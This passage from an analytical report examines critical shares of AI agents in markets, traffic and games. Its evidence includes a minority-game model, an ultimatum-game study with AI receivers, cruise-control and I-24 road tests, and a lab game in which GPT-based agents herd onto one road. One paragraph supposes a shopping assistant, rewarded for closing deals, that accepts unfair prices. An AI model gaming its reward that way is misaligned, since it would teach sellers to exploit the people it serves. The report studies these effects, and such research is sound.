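Agents can also destabilise a shared system when none of them is forced to act. In the minority game, which physicists have used as a simple model of markets, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Drivers choosing between two roads face a similar problem, because if they all expect the same road to be empty, they will all take it and fill it.

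Each agent remembers which side won in each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that assigns a side to every possible history of that length. With m = 3, there are 8 histories and 256 possible tables. Agents typically receive two random tables at the start, and in every round they follow the one that would have won more often so far. All agents see the same history, so those following the same table choose the same side.

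The size of the fluctuations from round to round depends on the ratio of 2^m, the number of histories, to N, the number of agents. When this ratio is high, agents hold such different tables that their choices are nearly unrelated. When it is low, agents crowd together, with many using the same strategy and making the same decision (*Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control*, 2016). Even when 101 agents draw from a set of 256 tables, agents with different tables often move together because many tables differ in only one or two entries.

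According to *Econophysics* (2009), a review of such models, the phase transition, where the group's behaviour changes in kind, occurs at a ratio of about 0.3374. This corresponds to about 24 agents when m = 3, 95 when m = 5 and 190 when m = 6. Below a certain ratio, the agents' attempts to outguess one another produce larger fluctuations than coin tosses would, which leaves the group worse off.

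The system works best at this transition, unlike at the critical share in a falling market. As agents are added one by one while m stays the same, the results of past rounds at first contain patterns that help predict the next winner. Newcomers exploit these patterns and so remove them, which spreads the group more evenly over the two sides. At the transition, the patterns are gone and fluctuations are at their lowest. Beyond it, further agents only add to the crowding. The risk follows a U-shaped curve, and an observer who tracked only the fluctuations would see them stop falling and start to rise, with no sudden disaster.

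The agents' behavior changes in kind between the two phases. *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* (Challet and Marsili, 1999) describes an uncrowded phase in which some agents settle on one strategy and never change it. In the crowded phase, agents keep switching to strategies that have stopped working because their past success attracted too many followers. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, reports that the fraction of settled agents seems to drop to zero abruptly at the transition, while the predictability of the outcome disappears smoothly. The guide does not settle which type of phase transition this is.

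Challet and Marsili also found that an agent benefits from having more strategies, because it has more chances to outguess the others. But if every agent gets more strategies, they all do worse, at least in the uncrowded phase. Similarly, the hiring firms each gain from using a shared algorithm but lose when all of them use it.

The basic game has no human players, so it gives a critical number of agents rather than a critical share. If people were added and chose at random, the simplest assumption, a critical number of 24 would be 2.4% of 1,000 drivers or 24% of 100. Real drivers notice queues and would probably avoid some of the crowding. The right value of m for a language model is also unclear. A language model can read far more than the last few results, which suggests a high m and little crowding. But if most assistants run on a few models that interpret the same information alike,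 the number of distinct strategies may stay small however much each assistant reads.

### When people learn from AI agents

People also change their behaviour in response to the agents around them. Evolutionary game theory models this as imitation, through which strategies that earn more spread. The models represent AI agents as players whose behaviour never changes, which is why they can influence everyone else. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in existing models a small fraction of agents that always cooperate can be enough to stabilise cooperation.

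Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, studied this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to a receiver, who can accept the offer or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. In their model, 100 human proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and 100 human receivers either accept any offer or insist on 50%. From time to time, a person compares earnings with another player in the same role, who may be a person or an AI agent, and may copy that player. The probability of copying player B, who earns π_B, by player A, who earns π_A, is:

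1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A)))

The intensity of selection, β, measures how strongly earnings affect the choice. If B earns 0.4 more than A, A copies B 51% of the time when β = 0.1 and almost always when β = 100.

The researchers first added AI receivers that always reject low offers. When β, which measures how closely people follow payoffs, was 0.1, a single AI receiver, about 1% of all receivers, was enough to bring both groups of people to full fairness in the long run. When β was 100, with nothing else changed, the critical share rose to 37%, or about 58 AI receivers.

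Strict AI receivers promote fair offers in two steps. Each rejection lowers the average earnings from low offers, so human proposers move towards fair ones. Once all offers are fair, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, and people drift towards strictness because they can always copy the AI agents. Generous AI proposers don't have this effect because they pay strict and lenient receivers alike. Lenient receivers still earn more overall by also accepting low offers, and human proposers still profit from making them. Under strong selection, generous AI proposers completely failed to promote fair offers.

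A third type of agent did better than both. It predicts the least that each receiver will accept and offers that amount, so receivers no longer gain by being lenient. Song and colleagues assume this prediction is always right, so their result is an upper limit on what such an agent could achieve.

The figure of 58 needs some caution because it describes how a population would divide its time between fair and unfair states in the very long run. Under strong selection, leaving the unfair state could take longer than any real population has. With 58 strict agents and 100 people who accept anything, a low offer still earns a proposer 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fair one. Low offers earn less than fair ones only with more than 80 strict agents, or 44% of receivers. The single-agent result also assumes that people almost never try a new behaviour on their own. If they experimented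 often, one agent's steady example would matter much less.

The same payoffs imply that AI agents could make people less fair. If a developer rewarded a shopping assistant for closing deals, and it therefore accepted any tolerable price, unfair offers would become more profitable and sellers would learn to make more of them. Song and colleagues did not test such an agent.

### When people's choices set the agent share

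All of these models take the number of AI agents as given. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) instead models their share as the result of people's choices. People who use AI can check its work or accept it unchecked. Accepting is faster, but uncaught errors end up in the documents, code and data that others rely on. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by accepting, whatever others do, but everyone would be better off if they all checked.

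The second part of the argument concerns lock-in, in which people stay with an inferior option because so many others use it. If n is the number of people who delegate without checking, the benefit to each of them is:

U(n) = P(n) / C + r × n

P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort that delegation takes, and r is the gain from doing what others do, for example because colleagues expect work at the same speed. Hila suggests that quality may rise at first but fall beyond some level of use, as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Each person's benefit can still keep rising as long as the gain from doing what others do outweighs the loss of quality.

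An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a critical share. Let n now be the fraction of people who delegate, let quality fall from 1 to 0.5 as n goes from 0 to 1, and set C = 1 and r = 0.8. Delegating is then worth 1 + 0.3n. Hila gives no formula for people who check, but suppose that checking is worth 1.6 − 0.9n, falling with n because careful workers fall behind faster rivals and have more of other people's errors to find. The two are equal at n = 0.5, which is the critical share. Below it, checking is worth more and delegation dies out, while above it, delegation spreads to everyone. Each person then gets 1.3, less than the 1.6 they would get if everyone checked, but anyone who switched back to checking while the others delegated would get only 0.7.

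This critical share exists only because checking is the better choice for each user when most others check. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, delegating is always the better choice, so it would spread from any starting point, with no critical share. A temporary push towards checking could solve the problem if a critical share exists, but would wear off in a prisoner's dilemma. Hila describes both mechanisms without saying which dominates, and offers no data. Hila also describes a middle outcome, in which a lasting minority of careful users prevents full lock-in.

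### What one would have to measure

Each model locates its critical share with different quantities:

| Model | Quantities needed |
|---|---|
| Loop gain | How much agents sell after a fall, how many sell at once, and how far their sales move the price under stress |
| Gennotte and Leland | The amount of automatic selling, and how much of it other investors expect and can recognise |
| Minority game | The number of agents, and how many truly different strategies they use |
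| Fixed-behaviour agents | How readily people copy those who earn more, how often they experiment, and whether they copy machines |
| Delegation | The quality of work at different levels of delegation, and the costs and benefits of checking |

Loop gain is the closest to being measurable. Kohli proposes multiplying two estimates, one of how much prices move with agents' trades on the same day and one of how much agents trade in response to the previous day's price. The first estimate could be too high, because bad news makes agents sell and also lowers the price directly. A supervisor would also need data on agents' combined trades, which do not yet exist at scale. Data from calm periods may also contain little relevant information. When Kohli used the first half of 240 simulated histories to predict losses in the second half, a fragility index predicted them equally well with and without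 the loop gain.

For investors who trade with borrowed money, some of the inputs are available from accounts. *A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability* (Adrian, Borowiecki and Tepper, 2014) models investors who must cover a fixed fraction of their holdings, the margin, with their own money. With a margin of 10%, an investor with $10 can hold $100 of an asset. If its price falls by 1%, the investor has only $9 left, which supports a holding of $90, and must sell $9 of the asset. Adrian and colleagues calculate that with this margin, if the elasticity of other investors' demand is 1, the market becomes unstable once the borrowers' own money reaches 1% of total demand for the asset, at which point they hold 10% of it.

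They tested the method in hindsight on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose losses in 1998 led the Federal Reserve to organise a private rescue. The fund's positions appeared too small to destabilise the markets for shares or American government bonds, but large enough to destabilise those for bank funding and for bets on share volatility.

The critical holding still depends on elasticity. With the same 10% margin, their condition gives a critical holding of about 65% of the market if elasticity is 17, as in the traditional model. The critical holding falls to about 0.1% if elasticity is 0.01, as the 1987 crash would imply if the insurers had caused all of it. Better data on AI agents would not narrow that range, because elasticity describes the investors on the other side of the trade.

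The quantities in the models of learning and delegation describe human behavior, so they can't be estimated from market records. An experiment could estimate β by recording how often participants copy a better-paid player, and whether they copy a machine as readily as a person. Delegation is harder to study because researchers can't tell from a finished report whether anyone checked it, and people who skipped the check have a reason not to admit it.

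## Tests on tracks and highways with automated cars

Feedback is easier to measure on a road than in a market, because researchers can have one car slow by a known amount and record how much the car behind it slows. Most road experiments cover how cars follow one another in a lane and leave out how drivers choose between two roads and what happens when a robotaxi stops in traffic.

### How a jam forms without an obstacle

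Suppose a driver in dense traffic slows by 2 km/h. The driver behind reacts a moment later, when the gap between the cars has already shrunk, and slows by slightly more to restore it. Each driver further back slows by more still, until someone has to stop. Cars leave the front of this jam while others join the back, so it moves backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. Traffic researchers call it a phantom jam because no accident or roadworks caused it.

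A line of cars has string stability if a change of speed shrinks as it passes from car to car. If every car slows by 0.9 times as much as the one ahead, a drop of 10 km/h becomes 3.5 km/h after ten cars. If every car slows by 1.1 times as much, the same drop becomes 26 km/h. Engineers call this factor the car's gain. A driver would barely notice a gain slightly above 1, but it greatly amplifies a slowdown over a long queue.

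### The share at which a line becomes stable

Because each car multiplies the change it receives, the effect of a whole line is the product of the individual gains. Suppose that automated cars have a gain of a, human drivers have a gain of b, and a share p of the N cars is automated. Then:

Change at the back / change at the front = a^(pN) × b^((1−p)N)

The line is neutral when this ratio equals 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives p ln a + (1−p) ln b = 0, so the neutral share is:

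p* = −ln b / (ln a − ln b)

With the illustrative values a = 0.80 and b = 1.05, p* is about 18%. Each automated car removes a fifth of any disturbance, which offsets the growth caused by four or five human drivers. In a line of 100 cars, a disturbance grows 131-fold if all the drivers are human and about ninefold if 10% of the cars are automated. If 30% are automated, it shrinks to 4% of its original size.

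Whether this counts as a critical share depends on the length of the line. The change is gradual in a line of 20 cars, where the disturbance grows by about half when 10% of the cars are automated and shrinks by about half when 30% are. The change is abrupt in a line of 1,000 cars, where the disturbance grows 13-fold at a 17% share but shrinks to 6% of its original size at 19%.

Other invented values for the two gains give very different results:

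| Gain of automated cars | Gain of human drivers | Effect of the automated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.05 | Stable above about 5% |
| 0.80 | 1.05 | Stable above about 18% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | Stable above about 49% |
| 0.80 | 1.10 | Stable above about 30% |
| 1.02 | 1.05 | Unstable at every share, but less so as the share rises |
| 1.02 | 0.99 | Stable below about 34%, unstable above |

In the last row, automated cars destabilise traffic that human drivers would have kept stable. The same formula applies, so you can't tell just from knowing that a critical share exists whether shares above or below it are safe.

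The rule simplifies real driving. A car's gain varies with the frequency of the disturbance. The car may damp a sudden tap on the brakes but amplify a slow change over a minute, so a line is stable only if the product of its cars' gains stays below 1 at every frequency. The rule also fails for large disturbances, because a car that has stopped can't slow any further. Finally, it assumes that a car responds the same way no matter which car it follows.

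### One controlled car on a ring

The best-known evidence that a small share of automated cars can be enough to dissipate traffic waves comes from Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They copied an earlier Japanese experiment in which waves appeared among cars driving around a ring, even without junctions or lane changes. Their ring was 260 metres around and held 21 or 22 cars. They told drivers to follow the car ahead without falling behind and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared within one to three minutes in all three tests. One car began to drive differently after the waves had lasted at least 45 seconds.

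The controlled car aimed for the average speed of the traffic instead of speeding up to catch the car ahead. When the car ahead sped up out of a jam, a gap opened, and when it braked for the next jam, the gap shrank. The controlled car could therefore keep a steady speed, and so could the drivers behind it.

| Who controlled the car's speed | Speed variation | Fuel use | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
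| Computer, with a target speed set by an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained human driver, with a target speed set by an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Computer, using its own estimate of the average speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The middle row involves no automation. A person who had practised driving at a steady speed cut the variation by half, nearly as much as the computer that worked without outside help. The benefit came from how the car drove, and automation is one way to get many cars to drive like that.

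The computer's best result also depended on someone choosing the right target speed. That target was 7.5 metres per second, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic. When the researchers raised it to 8, the controlled car repeatedly caught up with the car ahead and had to slow down, and a wave returned.

These percentages favor the controller because they compare the best period of control with the first period of waves. The results are less impressive when compared with the smooth traffic at the start. In the last test in the table, throughput was 2,160 cars an hour before the first strong wave, 1,755 during it and 1,711 under control. The controlled car calmed the traffic but did not restore the lost flow. Each method had only one test, which lasted less than ten minutes.

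A ring track makes damping waves easier in one respect, because every wave must pass through the controlled car once a lap. Gains multiply from car to car, so if 20 human drivers each amplify a disturbance by 5%, the controlled car has to remove 62% of what reaches it on each lap to keep the disturbance from growing. On a highway, a disturbance that starts behind the controlled car never reaches it, and other drivers can move into the gap in front of the car.

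### Cruise control in cars on sale

Manufacturers design adaptive cruise control mainly for safety and comfort. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested it in seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove a set pattern of speeds, and the test car followed with cruise control on, at both its shortest and longest distance settings. The tests covered more than 1,200 miles. All seven systems were string unstable at both settings.

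The researchers reached this verdict by fitting a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

Acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus T seconds of travel at the current speed. The constants k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car corrects its distance and its speed. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, a study of a single 2015 electric car, give a stability condition for this rule that simplifies to:

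k₁T²/2 + k₂T ≥ 1

Cars can therefore become stable by leaving more time behind the car ahead or by responding more strongly. With the values fitted to the seven 2018 models, the left side of the condition is between 0.15 and 0.45, far below the 1 needed for stability. The condition ignores sensor delay, which would usually make the cars less stable. A longer following-distance setting raised T to about two seconds, but it also made every model respond less strongly to differences in speed, which cancelled part of the benefit.

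Gunter and Gloudemans's team then put seven identical cars in a line, at the shortest distance setting, behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before, until the last had slowed by 25 mph and its cruise control switched off because it had reached its minimum operating speed. This implies that each car multiplied the drop in speed by about 1.23 on average. A simulation with the fitted rule had predicted that the last car would slow by only 21 mph, so the fitted values may understate the instability. At the longest distance setting, the simulated disturbance grew much more slowly.

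These results show that not every automated car will calm traffic as the one on the ring did. If human drivers have a gain of 1.05, no share of cars with a gain of 1.23 can stabilise the line, and each additional one makes it worse. Human drivers also amplify disturbances, but Gunter and colleagues did not test them in the same conditions. If human drivers have a higher gain than the cruise control, replacing them with automated cars would still help.

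The 2018 models may not represent cars on sale now. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) summarises research that includes experiments published in 2021, in which commercial systems were more likely to amplify disturbances at low speeds. Lyu and colleagues also analysed recordings of automated cars in traffic, including some from Waymo. They estimated much weaker amplification, with nine out of ten gains below about 1.07 even at 10 metres per second, the slowest speed they examined. At 20 metres per second, close to the speed of the seven-car test, typical responses did not amplify disturbances.

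Part of this difference could reflect better software, but the methods also differ. The seven-car test used one model at its shortest distance setting, while the recordings cover several kinds of vehicle on different roads. Lyu and colleagues inferred the gains from clips only four seconds long, using a rule with no reaction delay. In their analysis, the disturbances that the cars amplified last about a minute or longer, so each clip covers only a small part of one. Testing a line of current production cars behind a braking lead car would give more direct evidence.

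### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a consortium of universities working with Nissan, General Motors and Toyota applied the idea of the ring test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) describes the design. Over five mornings, the team sent 100 cars into rush-hour traffic on two fixed routes, using more than 150 trained drivers. Automation controlled the cars' speed while a driver stayed at the wheel, and the team tried several control methods. Nearly 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the movements of the test cars and the surrounding traffic.

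The organisers expected the controlled cars to make up 1–3% of traffic. By the product rule, a 2% share can cancel the amplification from human drivers with a gain of 1.05 only if each controlled car removes about 91% of every disturbance. To do that, the car would need to leave a large gap in front of it, which other drivers could fill.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed results for one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 in the third of four lanes. Its software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One kept enough distance to stop if the car ahead braked hard, another moved the car towards a target speed, and the third anticipated the braking of the car ahead. The target speed was based on information about traffic further down the road when available, and otherwise on the recent speed of the car in front.

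Hayat and colleagues followed the RAV4 through a single traffic wave. The variance in speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres of its lane behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. The car held a steady speed while traffic in front stopped and started, until it caught up with the densest part of the wave and had to slow down.

The 52% cut is in variance, whereas the ring figures are for standard deviation, the square root of variance. It equals a 31% cut in standard deviation, so it is smaller relative to the ring results than it first appears. The ring test's best result equals a cut of about 96% in variance.

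The calming effect also faded with distance. Oscillations began to return about 600 metres behind the RAV4. The comparison with the 1,400 metres ahead came out as follows:

| Stretch behind the RAV4 | Speed variance compared with traffic ahead |
|---|---|
| First 200 m | 58% lower |
| First 600 m | 52% lower |
| First 1,000 m | 22% lower |
| First 1,200 m | 11% lower |
| First 1,400 m | 5% higher |

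If each car in dense traffic takes up about 20 metres of lane, 600 metres holds 30 cars. If every controlled car worked as well as the RAV4 did on this occasion, keeping a whole lane calm would take about one controlled car in 30, or 3%. That is at the top of the range the organisers expected.

It is uncertain how much of the 52% the RAV4 caused. Waves change as they travel, so traffic behind a car can differ from traffic ahead for reasons unrelated to that car. As a check, Hayat and colleagues plotted the same stretch in the leftmost lane, which had no automated car, and the stop-and-go pattern continued throughout. This makes it more likely that the RAV4 had an effect, but they give no variance for that lane, and traffic can differ between lanes. Some of the other 99 cars may also have influenced the traffic used for comparison.

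The RAV4's results are good evidence that one car can smooth the traffic just behind it on a real highway. They can't show whether 100 such cars reduced congestion overall, because measuring the fleet's effect requires a comparison with similar mornings without automated control. Piccoli reported in February 2023 that preliminary evidence showed a significant impact, but gave no figures, and the team was still analysing the data. The most convincing test would turn the whole fleet's control on or off at random each morning, with the same cars on the road each time.

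### Simulations across the whole range of shares

No experiment has tested highway traffic at every share of automated cars from 0 to 100%, so evidence on the middle of the range comes mostly from simulation. *An anisotropic traffic flow model with look-ahead effect for mixed autonomy traffic* (Hui and Zhang, 2024) models traffic on a one-kilometre ring as a fluid whose density varies from place to place. In the model, human drivers respond to the density around them, while automated cars use sensors and radio contact with other vehicles to respond to the average density over the next 100 metres.

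At a share of 10%, the automated cars did not stabilise the flow. At 20% they reduced the oscillations, and at 40% the traffic settled faster. The critical share in this set-up therefore lies between 10% and 20%. The product rule's 18% is also in this range, but only because of the gains chosen for the example.

In a version with only automated cars, traffic settled more slowly when the cars responded to the whole ring than when they looked 100 metres ahead. Hui and Zhang suggest that conditions far away were irrelevant to what a car should do next. Traffic also settled slowly when cars looked only 15 metres ahead, because this gave them little information beyond what their nearest neighbour was doing. All these results assume that automated cars share information, which the cruise control systems in the road tests did not do.

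Lyu and colleagues took more than 10 million overlapping clips of one vehicle following another in real traffic and sorted them into four groups by whether the follower and the leader were automated or human-driven. They then fitted a standard car-following model to the clips and used the results to simulate traffic with different shares of automated cars.

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), having more automated cars reduced the number of vehicles a lane carried per hour, while at 20 and 30 metres per second it increased the number. This is because automated cars left more time between themselves and the car ahead than human drivers did at the low speed, and less at the higher speeds. A lane carries 1,800 cars an hour if they pass a point every 2 seconds on average, but 1,440 if they pass every 2.5 seconds.

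At low speed, automated cars left particularly long gaps when they followed a human driver. Such pairs are most common when the two kinds of car are mixed in similar numbers. This added to the loss of flow at middle shares, so the loss was not simply proportional to the share of automated cars. A city that extended the trend from a trial with few automated cars could overestimate the loss at high shares.

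The reversal may be partly due to where the clips of automated cars were recorded, since the high-speed ones came largely from highways and the slower ones often came from other settings. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the short gaps at high speed could reflect highway driving as well as automation.

More automation could also raise a road's capacity but make traffic flow collapse further when the road gets too crowded, so an authority that measured only peak flow would miss the harm. In simulations of a ring that gradually became more crowded, high shares of automated cars produced higher peak flows at the two faster settings. Once the ring was too crowded to sustain that peak, flow fell more sharply, and waves of slow traffic kept circulating. Of all the mixtures shown, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow after the collapse.

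The size of that collapse is less certain than the gain in capacity. Each simulated car kept the settings generated for its initial speed, even after traffic had slowed to a crawl. A car set up for 30 metres per second might therefore respond to a jam in a way that no real car in the recordings did.

### Why the same share can produce different results

In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, disturbances grew most when there were many automated cars and they tended to follow one another. In lines of 100 vehicles at 10 metres per second, the worst 5% of cases amplified a disturbance by a factor of about 3.5 or more. That factor fell to about 1.4 at 20 metres per second and below 1.05 at 30. To reach 3.5, each car needs to amplify the disturbance by only about 1.3% on average, which would be very hard to detect in a test of two vehicles.

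The clustering number O measures how automated cars are arranged in traffic, from 0 for random mixing to 1 for complete separation. If a share P of cars is automated, the chance that an automated car has another one directly behind it is P + O(1−P). With a share of 20%, this chance is 20% under random mixing but 60% if O is 0.5, which raises pairs of automated cars from 4% to 12% of all pairs.

The order of the cars matters in these simulations because an automated car behaves differently behind another automated car than behind a person, and clustering changes how often each kind of pair occurs. If each car's gain didn't depend on the car ahead, order wouldn't matter, because multiplying the same gains in a different order gives the same product. Clustering makes the line less stable if pairs of automated cars amplify disturbances, and more stable if they damp them.

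Some of the reported effect may come from variation in the number of automated cars. P is the average share across many random lines, and clustering makes the actual number vary more from line to line. With an average of 80 automated cars in 100, the standard deviation is about 4 cars under random mixing and 8 if O is 0.6. More of the clustered lines will therefore have extreme mixtures, which can raise the amplification in the worst 5% of cases even if the arrangement itself has no effect.

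Hui and Zhang found that the arrangement of automated cars made little difference to whether traffic eventually settled. When they concentrated the automated cars in one part of the ring, the early waves were larger but the long-run results were similar. Their automated cars respond to the density ahead without distinguishing human from automated vehicles, so their model leaves out the main reason order matters for Lyu and colleagues.

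In *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kerner (2020) simulated a single lane joined by a slip road. Even cars with string-stable cruise control could disturb traffic near the junction enough to start a jam and lower the road's capacity. An alternative system that allows a range of gaps, instead of constantly correcting towards one, caused smaller disturbances and fewer jams. Kerner developed this system and the traffic theory behind it, so independent tests would be useful. But the simulations show that a car can pass every test of following in a line and still disrupt traffic where other cars merge.

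The same share of automated cars can have opposite effects depending on lane policy. Suppose that 25% of the cars on a four-lane highway are automated, with a gain of 0.80, while human drivers have a gain of 1.05. Spread evenly, the automated cars stabilise all four lanes, because 25% is above the critical share of 18%. If they have a lane of their own, that lane is very stable, but small disturbances can grow into jams in the other three. Now suppose that the gains are 1.02 for automated cars and 0.99 for human drivers. An even mixture is again stable in every lane, because 25% is below the critical share of 34%. If the automated cars have a separate lane, small disturbances grow into jams only in that lane.

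## Laboratory groups of people and AI agents

A driver choosing between two roads has to guess what other drivers will do, as in the minority game, whereas a driver following another car only has to react to it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) turned the choice of road into a laboratory game and varied how many players were AI agents.

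### The two-road game

Each morning, N commuters simultaneously choose between two identical roads. If n of them choose a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, which is 60 minutes if half of them use it and 100 if all do.

If a share p of the commuters takes one road, their trip lasts 20 + 80p minutes and everyone else's lasts 20 + 80(1−p). Weighting each time by the share of commuters who experience it gives:

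Mean time = p(20 + 80p) + (1−p)(20 + 80(1−p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

An even split therefore gives the best possible average, 60 minutes. A 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes to the average, but a 90:10 split adds 25.6. The game doesn't require much skill, since 50 commuters who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes.

In the first experiment, all 50 commuters were agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each agent saw the rules, its own roads and travel times for the past five days, and usually a traffic broadcast. The agents could not communicate. Ezaki and colleagues ran ten groups with each of four broadcasts, for 60 rounds, and measured the results from the sixth round on:

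| Broadcast | Mean travel time | Agents changing road each day | Agents taking the road that was emptier the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 min | 7% | 4% |

Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents left the slow road every morning, and the jam moved to the road they switched to. The one-sentence warning added to the broadcast caused the opposite problem. It told agents that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The agents therefore avoided that road, which stayed clear, and the next day's broadcast recommended it again.

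About 96% of the agents ended up on one road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent could cut this to 26.4 minutes by being the only one to switch. The agents had slow trips day after day but rarely switched. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten groups to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every group.

This failure would not show up in the effective number of decision makers, because the group's average action hardly varied. The reported variances imply that the 50 agents behaved like roughly 30 independent ones, given how rarely any agent took the recommended road. Almost all of the 34 or so extra minutes came from a mistake that the agents repeated every day, and only about 0.2 minutes came from variation between days. A test for homogeneity therefore needs to check what agents do on average, as well as whether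 their actions rise and fall together.

The jam depended on the message agents were receiving. When the researchers replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times in round 31, at least 96% of the agents took the empty road the next morning, which moved the jam there. Average travel times then fell to 67–74 minutes within about twenty rounds. In Gennotte and Leland's market model, by contrast, withdrawing the bad news does not restore the old price.

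Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average travel time from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the bare tip raised it from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents then followed the tip. One rephrased version of the warning had the same effect as the original, while another gave an average of 83 minutes.

### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and settings, using five groups of 50 agents for each combination:

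| Model and setting | Tip | Tip plus warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 min | 70 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 min | 75 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 min | 78 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 min | 90 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 min | 88 min |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 min | 83 min |

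The increase of about 30 minutes therefore occurred in only one model, with reasoning turned off. The warning made the average worse in every row except Luna's default setting, but often by only a few minutes. For Claude and Gemini, most of the harm already appeared with the bare tip.

Better models may not solve the problem. Reasoning weakened the effect in GPT-5.4 mini, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default setting, crowded one road even without the warning. In one of these runs, 88% of the reasons it gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini in the same situation. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its choice, but the pattern is consistent with an agent that anticipates the crowd without being prompted. If every agent does this, they can all end up on the same road.

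All the AI agents in each group ran on the same model. Mixing models might break up the jam, but models from different providers make correlated errors. In this game, the warning pushed all three companies' models in the same direction.

### Groups of people

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online, put them in twelve groups of 20, and offered a bonus for short travel times. The six groups that received the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Both averages are almost exactly what would be expected if each person chose by coin toss. GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the previous day's travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

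People achieved this while responding to the broadcast in different ways. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire after playing with the warning, 96 said it had influenced them moderately or strongly. When asked about their usual response, 38 said they took the road that looked faster and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. People who often followed the tip in the first half of the game usually did so in the second half too. Only 11 of 120 people followed the tip in fewer than 10% of rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

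This comparison is somewhat unfair because every agent's prompt included an instruction to think about how other drivers might react, and the instructions for people did not. This could have encouraged the agents to try to outguess one another. It can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that received only the tip had the same prompt and stayed close to an even split.

### People and agents on the same roads

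The main experiment put people and GPT-5.4 mini agents in the same groups of 20. There were eight groups with 5 agents, eight with 10 and eight with 15, and all of them received the tip with the warning. People knew that some players were AI but not how many, while the agents' prompts did not mention people. The first and last rows of this table come from the separate experiments with only people and only agents:

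| Agents among 20 players | Group average | People's average | Agents' average | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 91% |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min | – |

The agents almost never took the recommended road in any of these groups, so people filled it. If people had chosen roads as people did in the all-human groups, the average would have been at least 68 minutes with 10 agents and 79 with 15. But they adapted as they played. In groups with 15 agents, people took the recommended road 62% of the time in rounds 2–5 and 95% in the last ten rounds.

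People managed this without knowing how much of their group was AI. Asked afterwards, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average, when the true figures were 25%, 50% and 75%. They only needed to notice which road was fast, and they changed roads 73% of the time after a slow day and 22% of the time after a fast one.

### How much people can offset

People's ability to compensate has a limit that follows from arithmetic. Suppose that all K agents in a group of N take the same road. If K is at most half of N, people can still produce an even split by filling the other road and, where necessary, joining some of the agents. If K is more than half, the best they can do is all take the other road, which leaves a share K/N on the crowded one. The smallest possible distance from an even split is therefore:

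max(0, K/N − ½)

With 15 agents among 20 players, this is 0.25. The best possible average is then 60 + 160 × 0.25² = 70 minutes, and the groups averaged 71.0, so people could hardly have improved the result.

One half is a critical share in the sense that the system changes in kind there, from a jam that people can remove to one that they can't. But the average does not jump at that point:

| Agents' share, all on one road | Best possible group average | Agents' time | People's time |
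|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 60% | 61.6 min | 68 min | 52 min |
| 75% | 70 min | 80 min | 40 min |
| 90% | 85.6 min | 92 min | 28 min |
| 100% | 100 min | 100 min | – |

A city that tried such agents at shares of 25% and then 50% would see almost no change in average travel time, and could wrongly conclude that the agents were harmless at any share.

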